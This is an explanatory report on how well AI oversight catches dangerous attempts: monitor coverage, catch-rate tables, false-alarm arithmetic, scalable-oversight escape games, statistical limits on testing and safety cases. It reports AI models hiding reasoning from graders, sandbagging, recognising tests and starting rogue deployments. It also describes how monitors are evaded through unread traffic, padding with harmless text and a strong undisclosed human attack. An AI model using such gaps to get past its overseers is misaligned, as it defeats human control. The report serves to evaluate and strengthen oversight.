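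Koessler and colleagues warn against counting the models that rivals are expected to release, since each company could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to. Small increases also add up. If ten companies each add an independent 1 in 1,000 annual risk, the total is about 1% a year, although each company can truthfully call its own contribution small. If each release becomes part of the accepted background, the next company measures its increase from a higher baseline.

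A regulator could avoid this by setting a limit for the whole industry and dividing it up, as the British did for Concorde. If people accepted a total annual risk of 1 in 10,000 and there were ten developers, each could be allowed 1 in 100,000. A new developer would then need part of an existing developer's share. No single company can divide the limit this way, and even a national regulator can bind only the developers within its jurisdiction. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, but until they do, each company that releases a model also decides how much risk everyone else bears.

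## What success rates has AI oversight reached?

Any limit on risk implies a minimum success rate for oversight. In the running example, keeping the annual risk below 1 in 10,000 required stopping between 97.3% and 99.99997% of dangerous attempts, depending on what happened after a missed attempt. Nobody has measured how well oversight stops attempts that could really cause a catastrophe. Companies and researchers have measured easier things, such as how much activity their monitors cover and how many staged attacks the monitors recognise.

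### How much activity do monitors cover?

Coverage, the share of AI activity that a monitor examines, limits the success rate because a monitor can't detect misbehaviour in activity it doesn't examine. OpenAI's coverage figure of about 99.9%, from March 2026, applies only to its internal coding agents.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside reviewers found a number of new weaknesses in the monitoring during three weeks of testing inside OpenAI. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that about 99.2% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through its general programming interface, the estimate was 75% to 94%, and very uncertain. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*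 reports that OpenAI says it has since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked this.

If dangerous attempts were spread evenly across that second body of traffic, a monitor that recognised every attempt it read would still miss the 6% to 25% that it didn't read. An agent that knew which traffic went unread could make all its attempts there.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two overlapping monitors that the company uses. Both run on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The *output monitor* reads what an agent writes, including its reasoning. It covers all output from the most commonly used agent software, and 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use. The *full-context monitor* also reads the instructions and data that the agent received. It examines a quarter of the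 exchanges in which the common agent software takes an action, a tiny sample of other traffic, and everything the output monitor flags. Most sessions contain many actions, which raises the chance that at least one falls into the one-in-four sample. For a session with ten actions, that chance is 94%.

People see few of the full-context monitor's flags. Filters remove 95% of them, and software condenses the rest into about 30 summaries a week for a researcher. Anthropic also says in the same report that researchers review around 50 sessions a week by hand.

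In April 2026, the two monitors did not cover reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards), which had separate monitoring. They also did not cover most evaluations, where Anthropic's three break-ins happened. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its leading agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### What goes wrong while the monitor catches up?

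These monitors read a session only after it has finished. Even with OpenAI's short delay of about 30 minutes, a colleague may already have accepted the agent's code by the time the monitor reports a problem. Anthropic accepts this limit and describes its own delayed monitoring as a significant defence against "the threats that we can recover from".

Carlucci, of the University of Oxford, and three other researchers looked for other ways such a system could fail by applying three methods from established safety engineering to public descriptions of AI companies' oversight. They found that an order to shut down an agent could come too late even if everyone did their job, because an alarm was waiting in a queue or the company's procedure was slow. Replacing a model causes another kind of delay, because the new model behaves differently as soon as it is in use, while the monitor is still tuned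 to the old one.

They also found that, besides the power to pause a model, three responsibilities are not assigned to anyone in the public record: keeping access rules up to date, reporting incidents, and assessing catastrophic risk, even though California law requires that assessment. One named role can approve a model's temporary use before an audit is complete, but no named role can withdraw that approval. Companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly.

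Oversight could also weaken through a series of reasonable decisions. Staff grant exceptions to access rules and delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, while each reviewer has more and more code to check. Deleting these alarm rules is especially tempting when the danger is rare. If something happens once every ten years on average, a rule that detects it perfectly still has a 61% chance of catching nothing in its first five years.

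Carlucci and colleagues worked from published documents, so they can't say how often any of this happens. They also assume that people and systems are doing their best, and an agent that deliberately exploited the delays could do more damage than they describe.

### How many staged attempts do monitors catch?

Anthropic tested two versions of its full-context monitor on many kinds of staged attempts and a few real incidents. The early version gave its verdict immediately, while the later one reasons in writing before deciding. The table shows the share of cases each version flagged.

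| Test | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Invented records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Hidden side tasks on the SHADE-Arena test, with the agent's reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| 69 successful side tasks on the Minimal-LinuxBench test | 70% | 93% |
| 20 hard cases from the MonitorBench test | 90% | 87% |
| The same hard cases after a long stretch of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
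| The same hard cases with harmless text before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Real internal cases of reckless or risky behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Best attack strategy found by an outside tester | about 0% | about 0% |
| All monitored internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

On the easiest tests, the later version came close to the 97.3% that the running example requires if only one miss in 100,000 becomes a catastrophe. But attempts were much harder to find when surrounded by harmless text. Anthropic considers the test with text on both sides less realistic because in practice it runs the monitor many times during a session, so an attempt is rarely buried in the middle.

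The outside tester, a METR employee, spent three weeks looking for ways past the monitor. Of the strategies the tester tried with moderate effort, the early version of the monitor could largely stop half and the later version three-quarters. The best strategy worked almost every time. Attacks written by an AI model did much worse. The monitor caught 14 of 15 groups of them, even though some of the prompts described the best human strategy.

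Anthropic has not published that strategy and thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to discover and use it. Anthropic admits that its protection depends significantly on secrecy, which would help less against a model that a knowledgeable person had secretly trained to attack. The other catch rates in the table are therefore evidence about attempts by agents that don't know the monitor's weaknesses.

Anthropic also argues that its monitors don't have to catch every attempt, because a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once. If a model has many opportunities and attacks at random on some fraction of them, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%, whatever the fraction. Anthropic concludes that the model will more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

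That is correct, but cases in which the model never attacks account for more than half of it. If such a model does attack, there is about a 58% chance that it attacks only once. The argument is stronger for a model that attacks more often. If a model averages three attacks, one that attacks at all has an 84% chance of attacking more than once. A monitor that caught 80% of attempts would then have a 96% chance of catching at least one of the first two. Developers could learn from that catch that the model is dangerous, unless an earlier, missed attack had already done irreversible harm.

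### Can monitors rely on a model's written reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a monitor more evidence than the action alone. In SHADE-Arena, an agent carries out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The later version of Anthropic's full-context monitor caught 97% of these attempts when the agent had reasoned in writing first and 94% when it had not. The miss rate was half as high with written reasoning, but the attempts in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

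When given only the reasoning, the output monitor flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations that Anthropic had selected for being stealthy. The rate was 97% when researchers removed direct discussion of the secret goal, so the monitor did not depend on such discussion. It also flagged all three models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

Its worst result was 72%, on single passages of reasoning that Anthropic generated by asking a model to play a misaligned character. In some of the misses, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic would like to catch the clear cases, but they aren't dangerous attempts, so 28% probably overstates the miss rate for attempts. The output monitor flagged 1.2% of real traffic.

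However, a monitor can read only what a model writes down, and the model may leave out important reasoning. In one training episode, Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from an automatic grader but left that reasoning out of its written notes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

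Such omissions may become more common if developers penalise a model for suspicious reasoning during training. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists this kind of pressure on written reasoning among the problems in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A high catch rate measured before such training may not apply afterwards.

### Can weaker models oversee stronger ones?

Anthropic's monitors run on a model only a little older than the one they check. But if AI becomes far more capable than people, every trusted overseer may be much weaker than the system it oversees. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much such a gap affects oversight by having AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it.

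They rated the players with the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, based on its results against every other model in the same game. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, then:

**chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))**

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Houdini that is 400 points ahead cuts it to 9%.

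Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. The researchers then estimated how quickly skill in each game rose with general ability. They expected skill to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise steadily, and level off once the model played perfectly.

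The four games imitate different problems in oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers act as Guards and try to identify one secret killer through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard judges which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program. The program must still pass its original tests but go wrong on an input the Houdini has chosen, and the Guard must not notice the flaw.
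- In Wargames, an AI at an invented company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to prevent it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the escape succeeded.

The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
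| Mafia | Helps both sides, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps both sides, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps the monitor, with little effect on the escaping AI | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate looks best only because a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, oversight failed in about nine cases out of ten. Encouragingly, the flaws that stronger models wrote in Backdoor Code were no harder for a Guard to spot. Those models won more often because more of their flawed programs worked as intended.

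Engels and colleagues also examined *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. The Guard has a better chance at each small step than it would against the strongest model, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

A chain of oversight steps helps only if the overseer already has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. Suppose the final Houdini is 800 points stronger in general ability than the first Guard, each general point adds one point of skill for both players, and a Guard is 800 points ahead of a Houdini of equal general ability. In a single step, the two gaps cancel and the Guard has a 50% chance of success. With two steps, it has a 91% chance at each and an 83% chance of succeeding at both. Five steps raise the total to 88%, but adding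 more steps after that lowers it because each one is another chance to fail. If the Guard had no advantage over an equal opponent, one step would succeed 1% of the time and two steps only 0.8%.

The rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game, so adding more steps would not improve them. They also fall further as the gap grows. But Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from single games rather than running whole chains of models. They assumed that the steps were independent and that skill kept rising at the same rate. The models were only playing roles, and some, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. A real overseer would also have sandboxes and access controls to help it. The 9.4% rate is therefore a reason not to rely on a much weaker overseer alone, but it is weak evidence about how much a whole company's oversight would miss.

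Engels and colleagues suggest measuring repeated risks by the "half-life" of control, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half. If people had to build a new chain every year and each had a 10% chance of a fatal failure, the half-life would be about 6.6 years. At 1%, it would be about 69 years.

### How reliable are human reviewers?

The most direct measurement is Anthropic's test, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. An engineer who reads a colleague's code or investigates a serious alarm would probably do better. But experts are also prone to the weaknesses behind this result, which are *automation bias* (the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it properly) and *alert fatigue* (losing attention after seeing too many false alarms).

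Carlucci and colleagues describe how automation bias could affect code review. An agent submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code fits it instead of working out independently what the code does. They argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would have this problem. Over months, agents also write more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use as a standard, so an agent's blind spot can become part of that standard. These arguments are based on how the work is organised. The study did not observe any reviewers.

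Anthropic is more optimistic about its own staff. It says they know Mythos Preview's common mistakes and have good reason to check for them, so they don't blindly trust it. That is plausible for a model that often makes mistakes. A reviewer who finds an error in one change out of ten gets regular practice and reminders to be careful. If later models make an error in one change out of 10,000, the same reviewer might go for years without finding one, and would be less likely to notice a deliberate flaw.

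A company could measure how well its reviewers catch flaws by planting known flaws in ordinary work and counting how many they find. This would also give reviewers something to catch. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well its staff investigate incidents after an alarm, so even its figures for the monitors do not cover this last human step.

### One real alarm among a thousand

A monitor can be very accurate and still produce alarms that are almost all false. In the running example, agents take a million actions a day, and one of them is a dangerous attempt. If the monitor catches 99% of dangerous attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day and, on nearly all days, one correct alarm.

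**share of alarms that are real = real attempts caught / (real attempts caught + false alarms)**

Here that is 0.99/(0.99 + 1,000), or about 1 in 1,000. The alarm is still informative, since the probability that the action was dangerous was one in a million before it, but anyone who checks it will almost certainly find nothing wrong. When real attempts are rare enough, false alarms outnumber them even at a low false-alarm rate, which is called the *base-rate problem*. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

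Checking 1,000 alarms a day at five minutes each takes 83 hours of work a day, which would keep more than ten people busy full time. If those people dismiss one real alarm in five because they have seen so many false ones, the overall success rate falls from 99% to 79%. The number of dangerous attempts missed each year rises from about 4 to about 76, even though the monitor is no worse.

Filtering the alarms reduces the work of reviewing them but can discard real ones. Anthropic hid five staged transcripts in a day's traffic, and its filter kept four of them while removing 95% of all flags. Five cases are weak evidence, since a filter that keeps only half of such transcripts would still have a 19% chance of keeping at least four. The filter also failed in practice when Mythos Preview twice deleted a large number of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the filter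 kept the flags from reaching a person. Anthropic thinks this happened because it designed the filter mainly to catch more dangerous behaviour.

The table applies different arrangements to the example's 365 dangerous attempts a year, using the invented monitor above.

| Arrangement | False alarms that people check each day | Dangerous attempts missed each year |
|---|---|---|
| People check every alarm and make no mistakes | 1,000 | about 4 |
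| A filter removes 95% of false alarms and a fifth of real ones | 50 | about 76 |
| People check 30 alarms a week, chosen at random | about 4 | about 363 |

With only 30 reviews a week, almost everything depends on how well software chooses what people see.

Anthropic's two versions of the full-context monitor illustrate the trade-off. The early version flagged 0.3% of traffic and missed 30% of the side tasks on Minimal-LinuxBench, while the later one flagged 1% and missed 7%. At a million actions a day, the later version would produce about 7,000 more flags daily. The comparison isn't exact, because the versions also reason differently, and the later one did slightly worse on the hard cases from MonitorBench.

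Combining evidence from a whole session can reduce false alarms. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and false alarms occur independently. About 950 sessions a day would contain at least one false alarm, but only about 46 would contain two or more. However, waiting for two flags would raise the miss rate from 3% to 19% for a dangerous attempt with five steps, if the monitor had a 50% chance of flagging each step. In practice, the reduction in false alarms would be smaller, because an unusual but harmless session tends to set off several.

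Automatic blocking, as in Claude Code's auto mode, avoids much of the human work because people only have to read alarms if the blocks continue. Developers can then tolerate more false alarms, as long as agents don't lose too much time and users don't turn the safeguard off.

### The miss rate for misbehaviour that nobody staged

The highest catch rates all come from attempts that researchers designed or asked a model to make. Developers most need to know how often oversight misses misbehaviour that arises on its own. Anthropic has two small sets of such cases. Oversight missed two of the seven incidents in the table of staged tests, and 17% of the 52 oversteps on which Anthropic tested auto mode.

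Even these sets contain only incidents that somebody noticed, and those may be easier for a monitor to catch. Suppose agents overstep their instructions 100 times and people notice only the ten most obvious cases. If a monitor catches nine of those ten and 30 of the other 90, its measured success rate is 90%, but its real rate is 39%.

Anthropic says its monitoring system uncovered several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. OpenAI's monitoring led to about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, according to Carlucci and colleagues. But neither company can calculate a miss rate from what it caught, because that also requires knowing how many incidents it missed.

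Without that number, outside assessors have to rely on judgement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The report bases this conclusion on tests, information from the companies and published research, and gives no rate at which oversight would stop such an attempt.

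One way to estimate the missing number is to compare two independent searches, as biologists do when they count animals. Suppose a monitor finds 40 real incidents in a year, staff report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitor found half of the incidents that staff reported. If it also found half of all incidents, there were about 80 in total, and 30 of them are on neither list. This works only if the incidents that staff notice are no easier for the monitor to find than the rest. If both searches tend to find the same obvious incidents, the estimate will be too low, and the error will be largest when agents are good at hiding what they do.

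## Can a very low failure rate be shown in advance?

Oversight can be reliable enough without anyone knowing it. Suppose one monitor misses 1 dangerous attempt in 1,000 and another misses 1 in a million, and a company tests each on 200 staged attempts. The better monitor will almost certainly catch all 200, but the worse one also has an 82% chance of doing so. If both get perfect scores, the company can't tell from this test which is better.

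### The rule of three

If the miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − m)^n. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect score, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is almost exactly −m, so nm is about 3 and:

**highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3/n**

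Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95% upper bound, which means that if the true miss rate were higher than 3/n, a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower, because that also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

In the running example, the miss rate needed to keep the annual risk below 1 in 10,000 depended on how many misses become catastrophes. The table shows how many staged attempts oversight would have to stop, without a miss, to demonstrate each rate. The last column assumes testers can produce 50 realistic attempts a day.

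| Share of misses that become catastrophes | Highest tolerable miss rate | Attempts needed without a miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 36 | about 110 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 3,650 | about 11,000 | 7 months |
| All of them | 1 in 3.65 million | about 11 million | 600 years |

Published tests are much smaller than the last two rows require. If auto mode had caught all 52 real oversteps and all 1,000 artificial attempts in Anthropic's tests, the results would have shown only that it probably misses less than about 6% of real oversteps and 0.3% of artificial attempts. At 365 real attempts a year, waiting for 11,000 would take 30 years, and waiting for 11 million would take 30,000 years.

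If the monitor misses one attempt, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the second row would need about 17,000 attempts. If the developer then repairs the monitor, the earlier results describe only the old version.

The second row also assumes that only 1 miss in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe. To show that from experience, people would have to observe about 3,000 misses without a catastrophe, but the example has fewer than four misses a year.

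Finally, the test attempts have to be independent and typical of real attempts. If testers wrote 11,000 variations on 100 ideas and the monitor treated all variations of an idea alike, catching them all would count as only 100 independent trials, and the miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider software that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten. A single failure would also be too little data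 for a confident estimate.

Engineers might instead repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

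Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period without failures before they can trust the repair.

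Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice. They thought this would help, but not enough, and concluded that nobody could yet validate ultra-high reliability in systems that depend on complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the standard's strictest level but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

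Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results doesn't avoid the problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for a hundred years and would probably see no joint failure. They might believe the system was about 1,000 times more reliable than it was.

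Engineers have to test flight software at roughly the speed at which it flies a plane. AI monitors do have one advantage here, because engineers can test them much faster than dangerous attempts arrive. Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers could reach the same target in about 16 months if a system received only one input a day and processed it in a tenth of a second. Dangerous attempts in the running example also arrive about once a day. A thousand copies of a monitor that took ten seconds per attempt could judge 11 million attempts in 31 hours.

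It is hard to find 11 million realistic attempts for such a test. AI models could write that many, but the attacks that AI wrote against Anthropic's monitor were much weaker than the best human-written one. Catching every attack of that kind would be weak evidence that a monitor could catch a skilled adversary.

### What if the argument is wrong?

Engineers can also rule out some failures by design. A computer without a network connection can't send data over the internet, and it doesn't take 11 million trials to show that. But the computer must actually be disconnected, and Anthropic's three break-ins happened because its test models were connected to the internet.

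Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much such mistakes matter when the estimated risk is tiny. An expert who calculates a risk is really giving the risk if the argument is sound. The full calculation is:

**risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)**

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

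A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument has a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important.

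In the running example, suppose a developer argues that the annual risk is 1 in 10,000. There is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 274.

| What the developer has | Overall annual risk |
|---|---|
| The original argument | about 1 in 3,600 |
| An argument for a risk of one in a million, equally likely to be flawed | about 1 in 5,450 |
| The original argument, with half the chance of a flaw | about 1 in 5,300 |
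| Two independent arguments for 1 in 10,000, each with a 5% chance of a flaw | about 1 in 9,200 |

Claiming a risk a hundred times lower helps only slightly more than halving the chance that the safety argument is flawed. A second argument helps most, if it would be enough by itself and doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Two teams that rely on the same test results may be wrong for the same reason.

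No argument is certain to be sound, so someone could misuse this reasoning to dismiss any reassuring estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that even a rough estimate of the chance of a flaw is useful, and that the remaining risk may be small enough to accept. The correction also matters much less for ordinary risks, and in their example it might change an estimate from 10% to 10.001%.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

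A normal test records only whether something went wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to each question. Two questions may both produce a refusal when asked once, even though one has a 1% chance of producing dangerous instructions and the other has practically none.

The highest such chance tends to rise as testers ask more questions, because a larger set includes more unusual ones. If p is the highest chance expected among n questions, −ln(−ln p) rises in roughly a straight line with ln n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest questions in a small test and extend it. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 among 100 questions and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 questions. Extending the line gives about 1 in 180 among 10,000 questions and 1 in 49 among 100,000.

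They tested this on questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the worst question were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

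A developer could try the same approach on a monitor that scores how suspicious each attempt looks. A test with 11,000 attempts might then support a forecast for 11 million. Jones and colleagues did not forecast beyond that thousandfold increase, and they studied models' answers rather than monitors. They also assumed that later questions would be like the test questions and that nobody would adapt to the model's defences. Even if a forecast were accurate to within a factor of ten, the true miss rate could be ten times the forecast rate.

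Another approach is to make the failure more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version. They collected its harmful answers and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version was 100 times as likely to write an answer, that answer counted as a hundredth of one. This method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

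Angell and colleagues also showed that judging a model by a single answer to each request can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

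The method reduces the work by a factor of 10 to 20, much less than the thousandfold difference between 11,000 and 11 million attempts. It also depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never shows, a small sample will probably miss it.

### Can a model's internals reveal failures nobody has seen?

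In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center tested methods for estimating the chance of a failure without having to find an example of it. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, far fewer than the leading models have. As a harmless stand-in for failure, they used the model choosing a particular word or word fragment as its next output. They picked events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and checked the true values by running each model on about 4 billion random inputs. The methods being tested could use only about 65,000 runs.

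One of these methods splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real cases into more than 4 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the event did better overall, and both approaches beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that use internal activity because a search can fail when the dangerous input is very hard to find.

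In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same tiny models and found that the search methods often estimated zero for the rarest events, while the method that recombines internal activity tended to overestimate them. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could consist of five steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the earlier steps have happened.

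This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one event to another, and it sometimes gave estimates that were far too low. For a developer worried about catastrophe, a method that overestimates risk may be the better choice. Predicting a single word in a four-layer model is also very different from predicting whether a leading AI system will sabotage its overseers.

### What can a safety case show?

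Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that other safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. A safety case is a structured argument, so it can combine test results with reasons for thinking that certain failures are impossible or harmless. This can make millions of tests unnecessary, but the chance that the argument is flawed then matters more.

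Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way. To do so, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at concealment as the most skilled people. The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both abilities.

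*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports an assessment of this case by six outside reviewers, who spent about four person-months on it. They praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, but found serious gaps. The tests gave moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on the tested tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

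The reviewers also doubted that causing severe harm requires great skill at concealment. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The ordinary checks failed without anyone hiding anything. The AI company had assumed that normal oversight stops people from causing severe harm, and concluded that an AI system would need exceptional concealment to do so. The CrowdStrike crash undermines that assumption, though it was an accident and so doesn't show that a deliberate attack would succeed.

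Barrett and colleagues had two broader objections to the safety case:

- **Human oversight:** The case didn't explain what the oversight consists of in practice. It compared AI systems with employees, but AI can work faster, produce more than people can review and make the same mistake in many places at once. Reviewers may also be tired, rushed or too trusting.
- **Product testing alone:** Tests show how a model behaved at one time. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, companies also have to show that they follow sound development processes and are well organised for safety.

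The case also had no clear expiry date, though it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and AI companies are working to improve some of them. A more capable successor could invalidate the case within months.

The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, and held the safety case to the standard of a real deployment decision. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or intended it only as research. Their criticisms therefore show that the argument couldn't support a high-stakes decision, not that the model was dangerous.

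Developers may also need a safety case before they train a model, because a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But before training, there is no finished model to test, so the developer has to rely on evidence about earlier models and the sandbox.

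### When tests differ from real use

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers couldn't predict a program's reliability in one environment by testing it in another. AI models can be sensitive to much smaller changes. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test that uses one wording may therefore greatly underestimate how often the model fails when many people ask for the same thing in their own words.

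A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. If developers are measuring how often it makes dangerous attempts, it may make none until after release. If they ask it to play the attacker, it may deliberately perform badly (*sandbagging*), which would make the monitor look better than it is. Barrett and colleagues objected that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. A model could even score low on a test of whether it understands its situation by hiding its understanding.

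Suppose a model behaves well in 11,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 1,100 provide evidence about how it would behave in real use. By the rule of three, the highest plausible rate of bad behaviour is about 1 in 370 instead of 1 in 3,700. If the model recognises every test, the perfect record provides no evidence about real use. Developers usually don't know which tests it recognised.

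Believing a situation is only a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's break-ins, one model stopped once it recognised its target was real, though another carried on. Developers therefore can't assume that tests make models look safer than they are.

Developers can reduce these differences by building tests from records of real work. Jones and colleagues also suggest applying their forecasts to a model already in use, so that developers can see the risk of a failure rising before one occurs. The forecasts would then be based on real questions, but developers would get some of the evidence only after release.

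Releasing a system to a few users first limits the danger but also limits what developers can learn. In the running example, if only 1% of the agents were released, they would make about four dangerous attempts a year. Even if oversight stopped all four, a miss rate of 50% would still be plausible.
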